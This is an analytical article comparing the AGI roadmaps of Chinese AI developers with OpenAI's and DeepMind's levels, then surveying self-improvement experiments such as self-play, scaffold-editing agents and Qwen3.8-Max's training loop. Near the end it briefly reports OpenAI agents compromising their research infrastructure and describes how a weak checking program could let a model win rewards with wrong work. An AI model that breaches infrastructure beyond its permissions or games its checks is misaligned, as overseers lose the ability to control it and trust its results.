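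In an internal letter that 张 quotes, Moonshot made it a priority to overtake the leading foreign developers and become the world's leading AGI company. This goal is relative to competitors, so Moonshot could meet it without anyone having built AGI.

At AGI-Next, Yang explained why he thinks the work should continue by quoting a conversation with the model Kimi, in which the reason given was that abandoning AGI would mean abandoning the upper bound of human civilization. A model is a questionable source on whether people should build more models. The answer also addresses only giving up AGI permanently, while most of the practical debate is about whether to slow down.

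### MiniMax: a wider Turing test

According to Xue (2026), a vice president who spoke for MiniMax at the Shanghai Forum, the company has defined AGI as "an agent capable of passing generalized Turing Tests" since its founding in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. "Generalized" extends the test beyond language to images, video and sound, which Xue gave as the reason MiniMax develops models for language, video and audio.

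Alan Turing imagined a judge exchanging typed messages. In the wider version, the judge might make a video call, and the system would have to hear that "lovely weather" was sarcastic and see the rain on the window. Xue didn't specify who the judge would be, how long the call would last or how often the system would have to pass. The test also measures resemblance to people more than ability, so a system that instantly multiplied ten-digit numbers would reveal that it was a machine.

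MiniMax uses OpenAI's five levels rather than its own. Xue went through them and said that models were approaching L3, the level of agents, with coding the closest. He didn't place MiniMax's own definition of AGI on this scale. Most people would pass a Turing test even though they have never invented anything or run an organization, as the top two levels require. A system could therefore meet MiniMax's definition at about L3, two levels below the top.

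Xue also said that MiniMax's mission was to share the benefits of AI with everyone, and that the company did not aim to build a superintelligent machine. Among the companies with a stated goal, MiniMax's differs most from Alibaba's.

In a July 2026 letter described by 字母榜, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, promised to take no salary until the company achieved AGI. He also pledged shares worth 4% of the company to staff over four years and another 1% to a fund for open-source developers. The salary promise needs a precise definition of AGI, because somebody will have to decide when his pay resumes. He wrote the letter around the time MiniMax's shares fell nearly 18% in a day, so he also had reason to reassure staff and investors.

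### Where rivals agreed and disagreed

On a panel at AGI-Next, researchers from three competing companies discussed what would come next. They were Tang Jie, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team and Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent. The fourth speaker was Yang Qiang, an academic known for federated learning, a way of training a shared model without pooling private data. Yang Zhilin was not on the panel, and DeepSeek did not attend the summit.

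In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the moderator proposed self-learning as the next paradigm after pretraining and reinforcement learning. Yao replied that Silicon Valley already widely accepted the idea, and Lin agreed that self-learning would be central. Tang thought that continual learning, memory or multimodality could set off the next change, which he expected in 2026.

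They agreed on the word more than on its meaning. Yao did not think it was a single method. A chatbot that adapts to its user, a coding model that learns a company's documentation and a system that explores a scientific question like a doctoral student would all be learning for themselves, but from different data and for different purposes. He said this had already begun, with Cursor, which makes a programming tool, training on live user data every few hours and Claude writing 95% of the code for its own project.

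Yao therefore expected gradual change, whereas Liang later described a singularity. They were partly talking about different kinds of learning. Cursor's method resembles Tang's weekly updates, while Liang wanted a model that could learn a job as an employee does. Yao's examples show that the first kind works, but they are little evidence of how close the second is.

He also thought the main obstacle was imagination. Researchers knew what success looked like when o1 solved a mathematics problem, but they had not yet said what a self-learning system should achieve, which might be consistently making money from trading or solving an old scientific mystery. This is a good argument for having some kind of roadmap, because researchers can't tell whether self-learning has produced the result they want if they haven't described it.

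Lin was more cautious. He believed that reinforcement learning was still in its early days, that talking to people did not necessarily make models smarter, and that longer contexts often made them dumber. He placed more hope in letting models think for longer and in giving them more initiative, so that they could be prompted by their environment without needing a person to do it. For example, a system running a greenhouse might detect a rise in temperature and open the vents without being asked.

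Lin worried about this too. He was more concerned about models doing the wrong thing than saying it, and he thought developers had to instil values along with abilities, as parents do with children.

Lin differs from Liang more sharply on automated AI research. He thought it might not require much self-learning, because training a model could become a standardized process. Understanding users seemed harder to him, because older recommendation systems had clear measures of success, such as clicks or purchases, and AI that reaches into every part of a person's life has no equivalent measure. If Lin is right, AI could start to develop its own successors before anybody solves continual learning, which would reverse the order of two of Liang's steps.

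Tang was most concerned about cost. He proposed judging developers by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources, and called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit. Tang was asking whether the next one or two billion dollars would be well spent, while Liang, who was confident in scaling, was asking whether larger models would still be better. Their views are compatible because larger models can keep improving long after the gains stop justifying the cost.

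Yang Qiang said that errors compound exponentially when several agents work in a chain, a problem that affects all the plans for agents. He wondered whether models needed something like sleep, which he described as the brain's way of clearing out noise. In one of his early experiments, too much memory interfered with reasoning, so a model that learns continually may also have to learn which information to discard.

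Yao thought that extra context often mattered more than a more capable model for Tencent's consumer products. If somebody asks what to have for dinner, for example, it helps to know that the evening is cold and what their spouse likes. He thought businesses, however, would pay for intelligence. An engineer whose model gets five of ten tasks right instead of nine has to spend more time finding and fixing mistakes. This suggests that a consumer company may feel less need for a ladder because its customers might not notice when it reached the next level.

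Yao considered OpenAI the most likely source of a new paradigm. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he told the summit that Chinese researchers could quickly master a method once others had proved it possible, but found it hard to commit to researching long-term memory or continual learning, which might not work at all. Four months later, Liang told investors that continual learning was DeepSeek's next step.

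### The claim that AGI has arrived

Luo Fuli, a researcher at Xiaomi, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved and that self-evolution would come next. Four months later, Zhipu's president, Wang Shaolan, said AGI was still a long way off.

Luo is right if AGI means one system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at a useful level. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme already rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", and by 2026 the leading models were far more capable than ChatGPT was then. The scheme's next level, "Competent AGI", is a much stricter standard.

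Her second statement narrows the definition further, because if self-evolution is still to come, AGI can't require a system to improve itself. An assistant that drafts contracts, finds faults in engines and teaches physics as well as a typical professional would count as AGI on this definition, even if each morning it had lost everything it learned the day before. Liang would say that it couldn't replace an employee, and Tang, who expects AGI to produce something as profound as relativity, would rule it out.

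Luo and Wang could agree on everything current models can and can't do and still disagree about whether to call them AGI. Yang Zhilin sees AGI as a direction, so under his view the question doesn't arise, and a company can never announce that it has reached AGI.

### The price of having no ladder

Companies without a ladder make fewer promises that outsiders can check. They have published no equivalent of Zhipu's threshold for Co-work. Yang predicted that AI would lead research in 2026 or 2027, but he did not say what would count as leading. It could mean that a model runs most of the experiments, or that it also chooses them.

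Liang made a clearer commitment when he said that the next generation of models must be able to learn continually. If DeepSeek releases a model it calls next-generation that can't do this, critics can quote him. But his remark is known only through a leak, and DeepSeek has never confirmed that he said it.

Keeping a roadmap private also has risks. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round, days after comments attributed to Liang about competition between the US and China went viral. The timing doesn't prove that the leak caused the suspension.

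One advantage of not publishing a ladder is that a company can change course without explaining itself. Moonshot could add agent clusters to its list in June without withdrawing anything it had said in January. DeepSeek could neglect its consumer app while its rivals competed for users, and nobody could accuse it of falling behind a published plan.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a ladder doesn't constrain a company much. Tang told the AGI-Next panel that Zhipu had debated its next move intensely at the beginning of 2025 and then committed fully to coding. Only weeks earlier, Zhipu had presented its first ladder, which had no level for coding.

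Outsiders lose more from the lack of a published ladder when a company's next step would need new safeguards. Zhipu's second ladder puts unsupervised work at the top, so a regulator can ask for evidence about a model's judgement before the company gets there. DeepSeek's equivalent step is a model that keeps learning after release, which creates the same problem for safety tests as Wu's third stage. Without the leak, regulators might not have heard of that plan until the model came out.

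## How far the roadmaps follow OpenAI and DeepMind

MiniMax uses OpenAI's five levels unchanged. Zhipu, Alibaba and StepFun wrote their own roadmaps, which may restate OpenAI's levels in different words or may resemble them only because the companies build similar systems. By late 2024 most large developers had a language model, were training it to reason and were connecting it to tools, so any accurate description of that work would have looked something like OpenAI's list. Of these roadmaps, Zhipu's first did borrow from OpenAI, but the evidence that the others did is much weaker.

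### The evidence of borrowing

In the 2024 talk introducing Zhipu's levels, transcribed by QbitAI, Zhang Fan took OpenAI's levels as his starting point. He also compared the two companies' progress to argue that Zhipu was roughly keeping up. He pointed out that OpenAI had announced video calls with its chatbot in May 2024 but hadn't really got them to users, whereas Zhipu had released its version to everyone in August.

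Self-learning isn't on OpenAI's list, but Zhang explained it partly in OpenAI's vocabulary. He said there had been early progress on ASI and "Super Alignment". OpenAI had used "superalignment" since 2023 for the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Zhang's argument for the self-learning level, that people can't label data for a model that knows more than they do, starts from the same problem. Zhipu may therefore have taken most of its levels from one OpenAI project and the idea for an extra one from another.

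TechNode's mid-2025 report that Zhipu "aligns with" OpenAI's roadmap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wording is the reporter's, not Zhang's, and could mean either that Zhipu had adopted OpenAI's levels or only that it found them sensible. The reporter described the roadmap as ending in collective intelligence, which is closer to OpenAI's top level, "Organizations", than to Zhipu's, scientific discovery, so Zhang was probably presenting OpenAI's roadmap. If so, Zhipu hadn't changed its own top level, and Zhang didn't see the two roadmaps as rivals.

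Alibaba's borrowing is clearer in tone than in structure. Afra's *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) argues that Eddie Wu's speech "borrows heavily" from Silicon Valley's optimism about the end of the world as we know it, but uses Chinese examples. The essay also says that Chinese founders study Silicon Valley very closely and that AI researchers in Shanghai were still waiting to chase its next breakthrough, which is a reason to expect borrowing. But Afra discusses Wu's style of prophecy and doesn't compare his stages with OpenAI's levels.

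Jiang Daxin of StepFun presented his stages two months after OpenAI's levels became public, and two of his three examples, GPT-4o and o1, were OpenAI products. Under OpenAI's levels, GPT-4o is a chatbot and o1 belongs one level above it, but Jiang put Tesla's driving software between them.

Having five levels is weak evidence that a roadmap follows OpenAI or DeepMind. Axios and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* both compared the Western schemes with the car industry's levels of driving automation, which are older than either scheme. Zhipu's "Touch High" plan also draws on cars, since its agent systems are supposed to reach "autonomous-driving level productivity", according to The Standard.

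Tang Jie also described AI as moving from perceptual intelligence to cognitive intelligence, and then to AGI. Chinese AI companies were already using that distinction in the 2010s, so Zhipu could draw on local ideas about stages as well as OpenAI's.

A roadmap may draw on a Western source without naming it. In August 2026, Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu set out four routes from AGI to superintelligence in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* Google DeepMind had published the same four routes in June, along with the same comparison between superintelligence and tens of thousands of human experts, but Yang and An credited only "current frontier research". Their article is a commentary, not a company's plan, but it shows how quickly a Western scheme can enter Chinese discussion without attribution.

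### The levels side by side

The table matches each Chinese stage to the OpenAI level that describes the most similar ability. "Partial" means the two overlap, but one requires something the other doesn't.

| OpenAI, 2024 | Zhipu, 2024 | Zhipu, 2026 | Alibaba, 2025 | StepFun, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | 1. Language | 1. Chat | 1. Emergence of intelligence | no match |
| 2. Reasoners | 2. Complex problem-solving | no match | 1. Emergence of intelligence | 3. Inducing the world's laws (partial) |
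| 3. Agents | 3. Tool use | 2. Coding (partial), 3. Agent, 4. Co-work | 2. Autonomous action | 2. Exploring the world (partial) |
| 4. Innovators | 5. Surpassing humans (partial) | no match | 3. Self-iteration (partial) | 3. Inducing the world's laws (partial) |
| 5. Organizations | no match | 5. Autonomous AI (partial) | no match | no match |
| not on OpenAI's list | 4. Self-learning | none | 3. Self-iteration (raw physical data, self-learning) | 1. Simulating the world |

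Zhipu's 2024 ladder matches OpenAI's for three levels in a row, then departs from it at the point where developers had no existing systems to describe. In December 2024 they had chatbots, o1, and agents that could operate a phone to a limited extent, but nobody had built anything that belonged on a higher level.

Zhang began with OpenAI's grading, so the better explanation for this pattern is that the company kept the half of OpenAI's list it could illustrate with existing systems and rewrote the rest. Two companies working independently could also have produced it, because they would agree about today's systems and disagree about the future.

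The 2026 ladder has less in common with OpenAI's. Its closest Western counterpart may be Anthropic's product range, which by early 2026 included the Claude chatbot, the programming agent Claude Code and the office-work agent Claude Cowork. 字母榜 calls Zhipu the Chinese company most like Anthropic in the headline of its article on Tang's letter. But Zhipu doesn't mention Anthropic when it explains the ladder, and any company selling an AI colleague might come up with the name "Co-work".

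### Where the Chinese roadmaps differ

OpenAI's list has no level for self-learning. An innovator on that list could invent a better battery without becoming more capable itself. Zhipu's 2024 ladder and Wu's third stage both require the AI itself to improve. A company aiming for innovators therefore needs to fund laboratories and scientific data, while one aiming for self-learning needs to fund ways for a model to check its own work.

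The ladders also have different top levels. OpenAI's fifth and highest level is running an organization, and its fourth is invention. Zhipu's 2024 ladder has no level for running an organization, and a scientific discovery, such as a new class of antibiotic, would come closest to its top level.

Zhipu has since become more interested in organizations. According to 字母榜, Tang talked in 2025 about the one-person company, in which one person directs many AI agents. By 2026 he expected companies with no people, where AI would do most of the work from management down. This is almost the same as OpenAI's fifth level, but Zhipu pursues it alongside long tasks, self-training and safety instead of treating it as the last step.

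Alibaba's roadmap continues past AGI to ASI, which OpenAI left off its list. Afra said Wu's speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap is clearer than OpenAI's that AGI is not the final goal.

Wu's demand for raw data from the physical world is the most original part of the Chinese roadmaps, at least compared with the Western ladders. OpenAI and DeepMind defined their levels by what AI can do, regardless of how it learned. If a model trained only on text and code became a better scientist than any human, that would qualify as progress on OpenAI's ladder, but it would show that Wu was wrong about what AI needs. Evidence could therefore count against his roadmap in a way that it can't count against a list of abilities.

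Zhipu's 2026 levels correspond to things a customer can buy. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* presents the levels alongside what the company has sold over time. Zhipu first sold the model itself, then individual calls to it, then subscriptions, and is now starting to sell finished tasks.

Customers are a useful check because they can refuse to pay for work they have to redo, but they also respond to price. A museum might reject a mediocre translation of its catalogue at 10,000 yuan but accept the same translation at 200 yuan and have a curator correct it. The model would then seem to have reached Co-work even though its translations had not improved.

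### Why none of them uses DeepMind's scale

DeepMind's 2023 levels rate AI by the percentage of skilled adults it outperforms, but none of the Chinese roadmaps does this. The companies haven't explained why, but DeepMind's scale would be little help in planning research. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 90th might require better memory, more data or a longer training run, and DeepMind deliberately designed the scale not to specify which. With a sequence such as "reasoning, then tools", a research team at least knows what to work on.

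Percentiles also take a lot of work to measure, because somebody has to choose the tasks, recruit skilled people and persuade them to try hard. DeepMind was still proposing how to collect human results in March 2026, more than two years after it published its levels.

A roadmap divided only into broad stages can miss a great deal of progress. Zhipu's interim announcement plots 27 leading models from five companies by stage of development, cost per task and score on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Over about 11 months and six versions, Zhipu's GLM models rose from 32 to 60 on the index while the cost per task stayed at around US$0.20. All six versions belong to the second stage of Alibaba's roadmap, which would therefore not show the improvement.

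Zhipu measures performance with the index rather than with its ladder. The index compares models with one another, not with people, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that a model beats 60% of programmers. Nor does it show how far the model is from replacing a programmer.

Zhipu's threshold for Co-work comes closest to DeepMind's approach because it depends on what professionals think of the work. Researchers could test whether a model meets it by, for example, giving 30 lawyers draft contracts, some written by the model and some by other lawyers, without revealing which were which, and counting how often they rewrote each kind. If the lawyers rewrote the model's drafts no more often than a typical colleague's, the model would be roughly "Competent" at that task on DeepMind's scale. Zhipu has not published such a test.

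### One coding agent on every scheme

In April 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.1, which it said could work alone on a single task for more than eight hours. Earlier models had worked for minutes at a time, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026).

Suppose a ferry company asks an agent of this kind, at ten in the evening, to move its booking system to a new database. The agent plans the move, writes the code, runs the tests and fixes what fails, finishing at six the next morning. Two engineers spend the morning reviewing the result and accept it after correcting how it stores children's fares. The schemes would classify the agent as follows.

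- On OpenAI's ladder, the agent is at level 3 if an agent is any system that takes actions, which is how Axios gives the definition. It is still at level 2 if an agent has to keep going for several days, as in Bloomberg's account.
- DeepMind's performance scale gives no verdict from one job. A rating would require many such jobs and the results of skilled engineers on the same ones.
- On DeepMind's autonomy scale, the agent is at about level 4, because the AI leads the work and people guide it. From ten until six, with everybody asleep, it was closer to level 5.
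- On Zhipu's 2024 ladder, it is at level 3, tool use. Zhipu also said that GLM-5.1 "self-evolves" during a task, which sounds like level 4. But an agent can improve its code all night without learning anything that it will still know on the next job.
- On Zhipu's 2026 ladder, this piece of work reaches level 4, Co-work, because the engineers reviewed it and didn't redo it.
- Alibaba's roadmap puts the agent in stage two, along with an agent that can only fill in a form.
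- StepFun's stages fit it badly. It acts, sees what happens and works out why, so it does some exploring and some inducing. It may never have processed a picture, in which case it has missed most of the simulating stage.
- On the staircase that Liang Wenfeng described to DeepSeek's investors, it belongs to the 2026 step, agents, one below continual learning.

The sharpest conflict is between OpenAI's level 2 and Zhipu's level 4. OpenAI's level, as Bloomberg defines it, depends on how long an agent keeps working, while Zhipu's depends on whether professionals accept the result. A better agent might move the ferry company's database in 40 minutes, which would make it more useful to the company but a worse fit for the "several days" that OpenAI described.

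Running time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. Zhipu's eight-hour figure is how long its model worked, and a model can take that long on something an engineer would finish in a morning. When OpenAI studied its own agents in 2026, it sorted tasks by how long a person would need. That is a better guide to difficulty, although someone still has to estimate the time.

The autonomy ratings also conflict. Zhipu reserves its top level for AI that pursues long-term objectives without supervision, so one unsupervised night doesn't qualify. DeepMind's scale rates autonomy by who leads the work at a given moment, which changed when the engineers arrived. If Zhipu and a regulator both called the ferry company's agent "autonomous", they could mean quite different amounts of freedom.

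StepFun's result differs because Jiang's stages are based on how much of the world an agent has learned to represent, while the other schemes are based on what it can do with a booking system. An agent could get steadily better at jobs like this one for years without advancing through his stages.

### The Western roadmaps of 2025 and 2026

The Western AGI scales in these comparisons are now old. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI regarded its levels as a work in progress in 2024 and planned to ask its employees, investors and board about them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was still referring to the five levels in January 2025. Since then OpenAI has given more attention to milestones that specify a job for AI to do and a date for reaching them.

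In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The technology news site The Information singled out the prediction for being so specific.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) made the later milestone the first of three goals, alongside accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The plan has no levels, and it states the 2028 goal cautiously, as an internal belief that AI may by then be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside people. Altman and Pachocki rejected automating everything, which they thought would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

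On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had developed its AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher due in 2028 would also be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

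On OpenAI's 2024 scale, the intern is roughly an agent and the researcher roughly an innovator, so OpenAI is in effect using one occupation to describe two levels. This makes the goal less general, since a system could be excellent at AI research but unable to do other kinds of work. It also makes the goal easier to picture and, to some extent, possible to test.

OpenAI also published figures on how its staff use agents. In mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human labour. As recently as the spring, the ratio had been below one. The typical researcher was using more than US$600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

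These numbers show heavy use, but not necessarily faster discovery. OpenAI's figures on individual tasks are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. "Intern" seems a fair description of a system that does a day's work but often needs help. However, OpenAI made the measurements itself and used another AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded.

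DeepMind's main addition is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on what might follow AGI. It keeps the terms AGI and ASI but drops the finer levels between them. The report defines AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with "Competent AGI" on the 2023 scale, though that level compared systems with adults skilled at the task. DeepMind's working definition has therefore moved closer to the one Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, preferred.

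Their bar for ASI is outperforming tens of thousands of experts who are given ten years. The ASI must also work perhaps ten times faster than the experts, and the experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI themselves and let it solve the problem.

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum. To give this some mathematical grounding, they use the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose:

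score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks count for more, because each extra bit of length halves a task's weight. An agent that excels only at Go gets a low score, since Go is one task among infinitely many. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a guide to what general intelligence means, so on this point DeepMind's report is no easier to test than Wu's third stage.

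The report describes four routes from AGI to ASI: making AGI systems larger, finding new methods, combining many AI agents, and having AI improve AI. The routes can all proceed at the same time, and each has a Chinese counterpart. Alibaba is planning much larger models, DeepSeek is looking for a way to make models learn continually, and Zhipu wants agents that work together like a company. Alibaba and Zhipu are also trying to get models to help build their successors.

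字母榜 was struck by how similar Tang's letter of July 2026 was to DeepMind's report, published a month earlier. But Tang can't have taken his focus on long tasks, continual learning and self-training from the report, because he had already made them the core of his post in May, before DeepMind published it.

### Have Western developers moved towards self-improvement?

OpenAI's public plans have moved toward self-improvement. Its 2024 list of levels did not include it, but by June 2026 the company's first goal was AI that does AI research. Altman and Pachocki expected such AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Zhipu had made self-learning one of its levels in December 2024, ten months before OpenAI announced its dates for automated AI research.

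OpenAI almost certainly didn't get the idea of self-improving AI from Zhipu. The Information described it as something companies like OpenAI had wanted for a long time. When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023, it said the aim was to build an automated alignment researcher. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. OpenAI's ladder left out an ambition the company already had, so comparing the 2024 ladders makes the two countries look further apart than they were.

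DeepMind has changed its emphasis less. Genewein and colleagues give recursive improvement no special place in the order of events and expect a great deal of progress without it. Each year, hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold annual increase in effective computing power.

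Recursive improvement could make growth hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. Under ordinary exponential growth, a quantity that doubles in the first year takes another year to double again. In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, and the total becomes infinite after two years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow the growth long before then, but they say nobody knows where the slowdown would begin.

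The American and Chinese companies also mean different things by self-improvement. OpenAI wants an AI researcher that runs experiments under human supervision, while people still decide which results to pursue and which models to release. This plan resembles the loop in which Qwen3.8-Max designed experiments and prepared training data for its successor. It is much less like the other half of Wu's third stage, in which a model adjusts its parameters after every interaction with the public.

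OpenAI was also more open about the danger than Wu. It said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a fast version was not necessarily something to pursue. In July 2026, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Tang's plan for Zhipu includes safety constraints but doesn't describe what would make the company stop.

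OpenAI has set a target date of March 2028 for its automated researcher, but Zhipu has set no date for full self-training, nor has Alibaba for self-iteration. In March 2028, outsiders will be able to ask whether an OpenAI system chooses its own research questions and answers them well. They will still need evidence beyond OpenAI's own claims, because the company assessed its intern-level research system itself.

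## Does self-improvement come last?

Zhipu and Alibaba both place self-improvement late in their roadmaps, but by September 2026 both had said that their models had begun to improve themselves. Self-learning is the fourth of five levels in Zhipu's 2024 ladder, and self-iteration is the last of the three stages described by Alibaba's Eddie Wu. Zhipu's management has said that a model can complete the levels of the company's 2026 ladder only in sequence. The September reports don't by themselves refute this ordering, because developers use "self-improvement" for three processes, some of which have progressed much further than others.

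### Three processes with one name

The three forms of self-improvement are continual learning, self-play and recursive self-improvement. A hotel's booking assistant learns continually if a guest complains that the lift doesn't reach the top floor and the assistant retains that information a month later without anybody adding a note. It uses self-play if two copies take turns acting as difficult guests and then train on the results. It completes one round of recursive self-improvement if it repairs a fault in the software that trains such assistants and the next assistant is better as a result.

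The table sorts the companies' main claims.

| Company | Claim | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | weekly updates would amount to continual learning | continual learning | proposal |
| Zhipu | models write, solve and check training tasks | self-play | in development |
| Zhipu | an agent speeds up the software that runs GLM models | recursive self-improvement, in part | results reported |
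| Alibaba | every interaction adjusts the model | continual learning | goal |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max designs experiments and training data | recursive self-improvement, in part | results reported |
| DeepSeek | the next generation must be able to keep learning | continual learning | goal |
| DeepSeek | a model that keeps learning could develop its successor | recursive self-improvement | forecast |
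| StepFun | agents will learn from their own experience | continual learning | forecast |
| Moonshot | AI increasingly leads the research | recursive self-improvement | under way, according to Yang Zhilin |
| MiniMax | its M2.7 model rewrites the program that controls it | recursive self-improvement, in part | results reported |

Zhipu uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly than the table does. According to AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), the company is putting 60% of its latest fundraising into a loop in which models produce their own training data and environments and improve the software they run on. Producing data and environments is mainly self-play. Other claims are too vague to classify. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, quotes Luo Fuli of Xiaomi as seeing "an implementable and actionable path" to self-evolution, which could mean any of the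 three.

### Learning after release

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could permanently learn facts from a text it had just read. The model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them, which changed its parameters. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it again. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. The model answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone.

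But as the model studied new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same parameters, so a change that records one fact can damage another. In September 2026, 虎嗅's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* still listed forgetting as an obstacle to full self-improvement.

A developer can reduce forgetting by retraining a model on old and new data together. This is practical for a company that releases an update every week, or every few hours for the programming tool Cursor, but much less so for a million assistants that must each remember a different hotel. Frequent updates already work. The least developed form of self-improvement is the kind Liang Wenfeng wants at DeepSeek, in which a model learns a job as an employee does.

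### Exercises that models set themselves

Self-play has gone further. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both invent short programming puzzles and solve them. For example, the solver could be given a program and an input and have to work out the output. A computer ran the program to find the correct answer, so nobody had to write puzzles or solutions.

The model also earned a reward for inventing puzzles of a useful difficulty. If s is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, the reward was

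reward = 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1
reward = 0, if s = 0 or s = 1

The model received a reward of 0.75 for inventing a puzzle that it then solved in two of eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solved. As it improved, it stopped receiving rewards for its old puzzles, so it had to invent harder ones.

This training raised a small Qwen coding model's average score by about 5 points on programming tests and about 15 on mathematics tests, even though every exercise was a program. That supports Zhipu's expectation that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other work, though mathematics is close to programming. The model had already learned to program from human text, so self-play added to human knowledge rather than replacing it.

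Zhipu wants to do something similar with real work. Its agents would collect tasks from the outside world, turn them into exercises, attempt them, write programs to check the results, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. The weak point is the checking program. If an agent turned a company's invoices into an exercise and its checker compared only the totals, a model could earn full marks with the wrong tax on every line, as long as the errors cancelled out. Further training would then reinforce the mistake.

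字母榜 points out that self-play saves engineers' time but may need more computing power than ordinary training. This tradeoff matters in China, where developers face a greater shortage of chips than of engineers.

### Models that help to build models

*当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, gives a useful test for full recursive self-improvement. An AI must identify its own shortcomings, propose a change, make it and submit it to independent evaluation, and must depend less on people with each round. According to the commentary, the public cases met these conditions only in part as of July.

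Most of those cases improve something around the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose algorithms, scores them automatically and builds on the best. DeepMind has applied it to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent edit the program that controlled it. They tested each new version on repairs to real software and archived versions for later ones to build on. The agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model inside it stayed the same.

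MiniMax reported a similar experiment in March 2026. Its M2.7 model analyzed failed programming attempts, changed its scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), ran tests, and kept or reversed the change. After more than 100 rounds, the score on MiniMax's internal tests had risen by 30%. The company also estimated that M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning researchers' workflow. But a better scaffold can only help a model make better use of the abilities it already has.

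Alibaba went further by letting Qwen3.8-Max change its own training data. During the 33-round experiment, Qwen's score on Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark rose from 40 to 45. 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) presents this gain as the result of the loop, whereas 李 attributes it to the loop and other post-training methods. Without a comparison run that omits the loop, nobody can tell how many of the five points came from it.

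In a separate test, Qwen3.8-Max spent more than 60 hours designing a chip component from a single specification. It called design tools over 10,000 times and reduced the component's area by 42%. 浙江日报 described the change at Alibaba as a move from manual tuning to autonomous evolution, but Alibaba's Liu Dayiheng said that self-improvement had only begun to enter training, inference and chip design.

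Anthropic's Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The stronger model usually performs worse than it would have if it had learned from correct answers, and the aim is to close that gap. According to 虎嗅's *RSI：当AI学会自我进化，强者真的会愈强吗？* (2026), the agents closed 97% of the gap, while people closed 23% in a week.

The agents chose and ran their own experiments, which is much closer to research than tuning a scaffold. But they worked for a combined 800 hours, or 20 working weeks for one person, so some of their advantage may have come from the number of attempts. A computer could also score every attempt, which is unusual in research.

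In 划重点KeyPoints' *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's Seed research team, thought that only "local loops" had worked so far and that full recursive self-improvement was still a gimmick. Agents can now read, change and run code repeatedly for a long time without help, which they couldn't do a few years ago. Joining such loops into one that produces a new model is a much larger job.

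### Tang Jie's case for recursive self-improvement

Tang, Zhipu's founder, nevertheless regards recursive self-improvement as a critical route to AGI. In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Li (2026) reports Tang's argument that AI able to improve its own development could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight.

Tang's September post shows how he expects this to work. Zhipu had to run GLM-5.3-Flash on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Memory and bandwidth were tight, the software was immature, and engineers often had to guess at what the documentation left out. Within two weeks, throughput was 3.2 times its starting level. An agent driven by GLM-5.3 did most of the work, according to 第一财经's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026).

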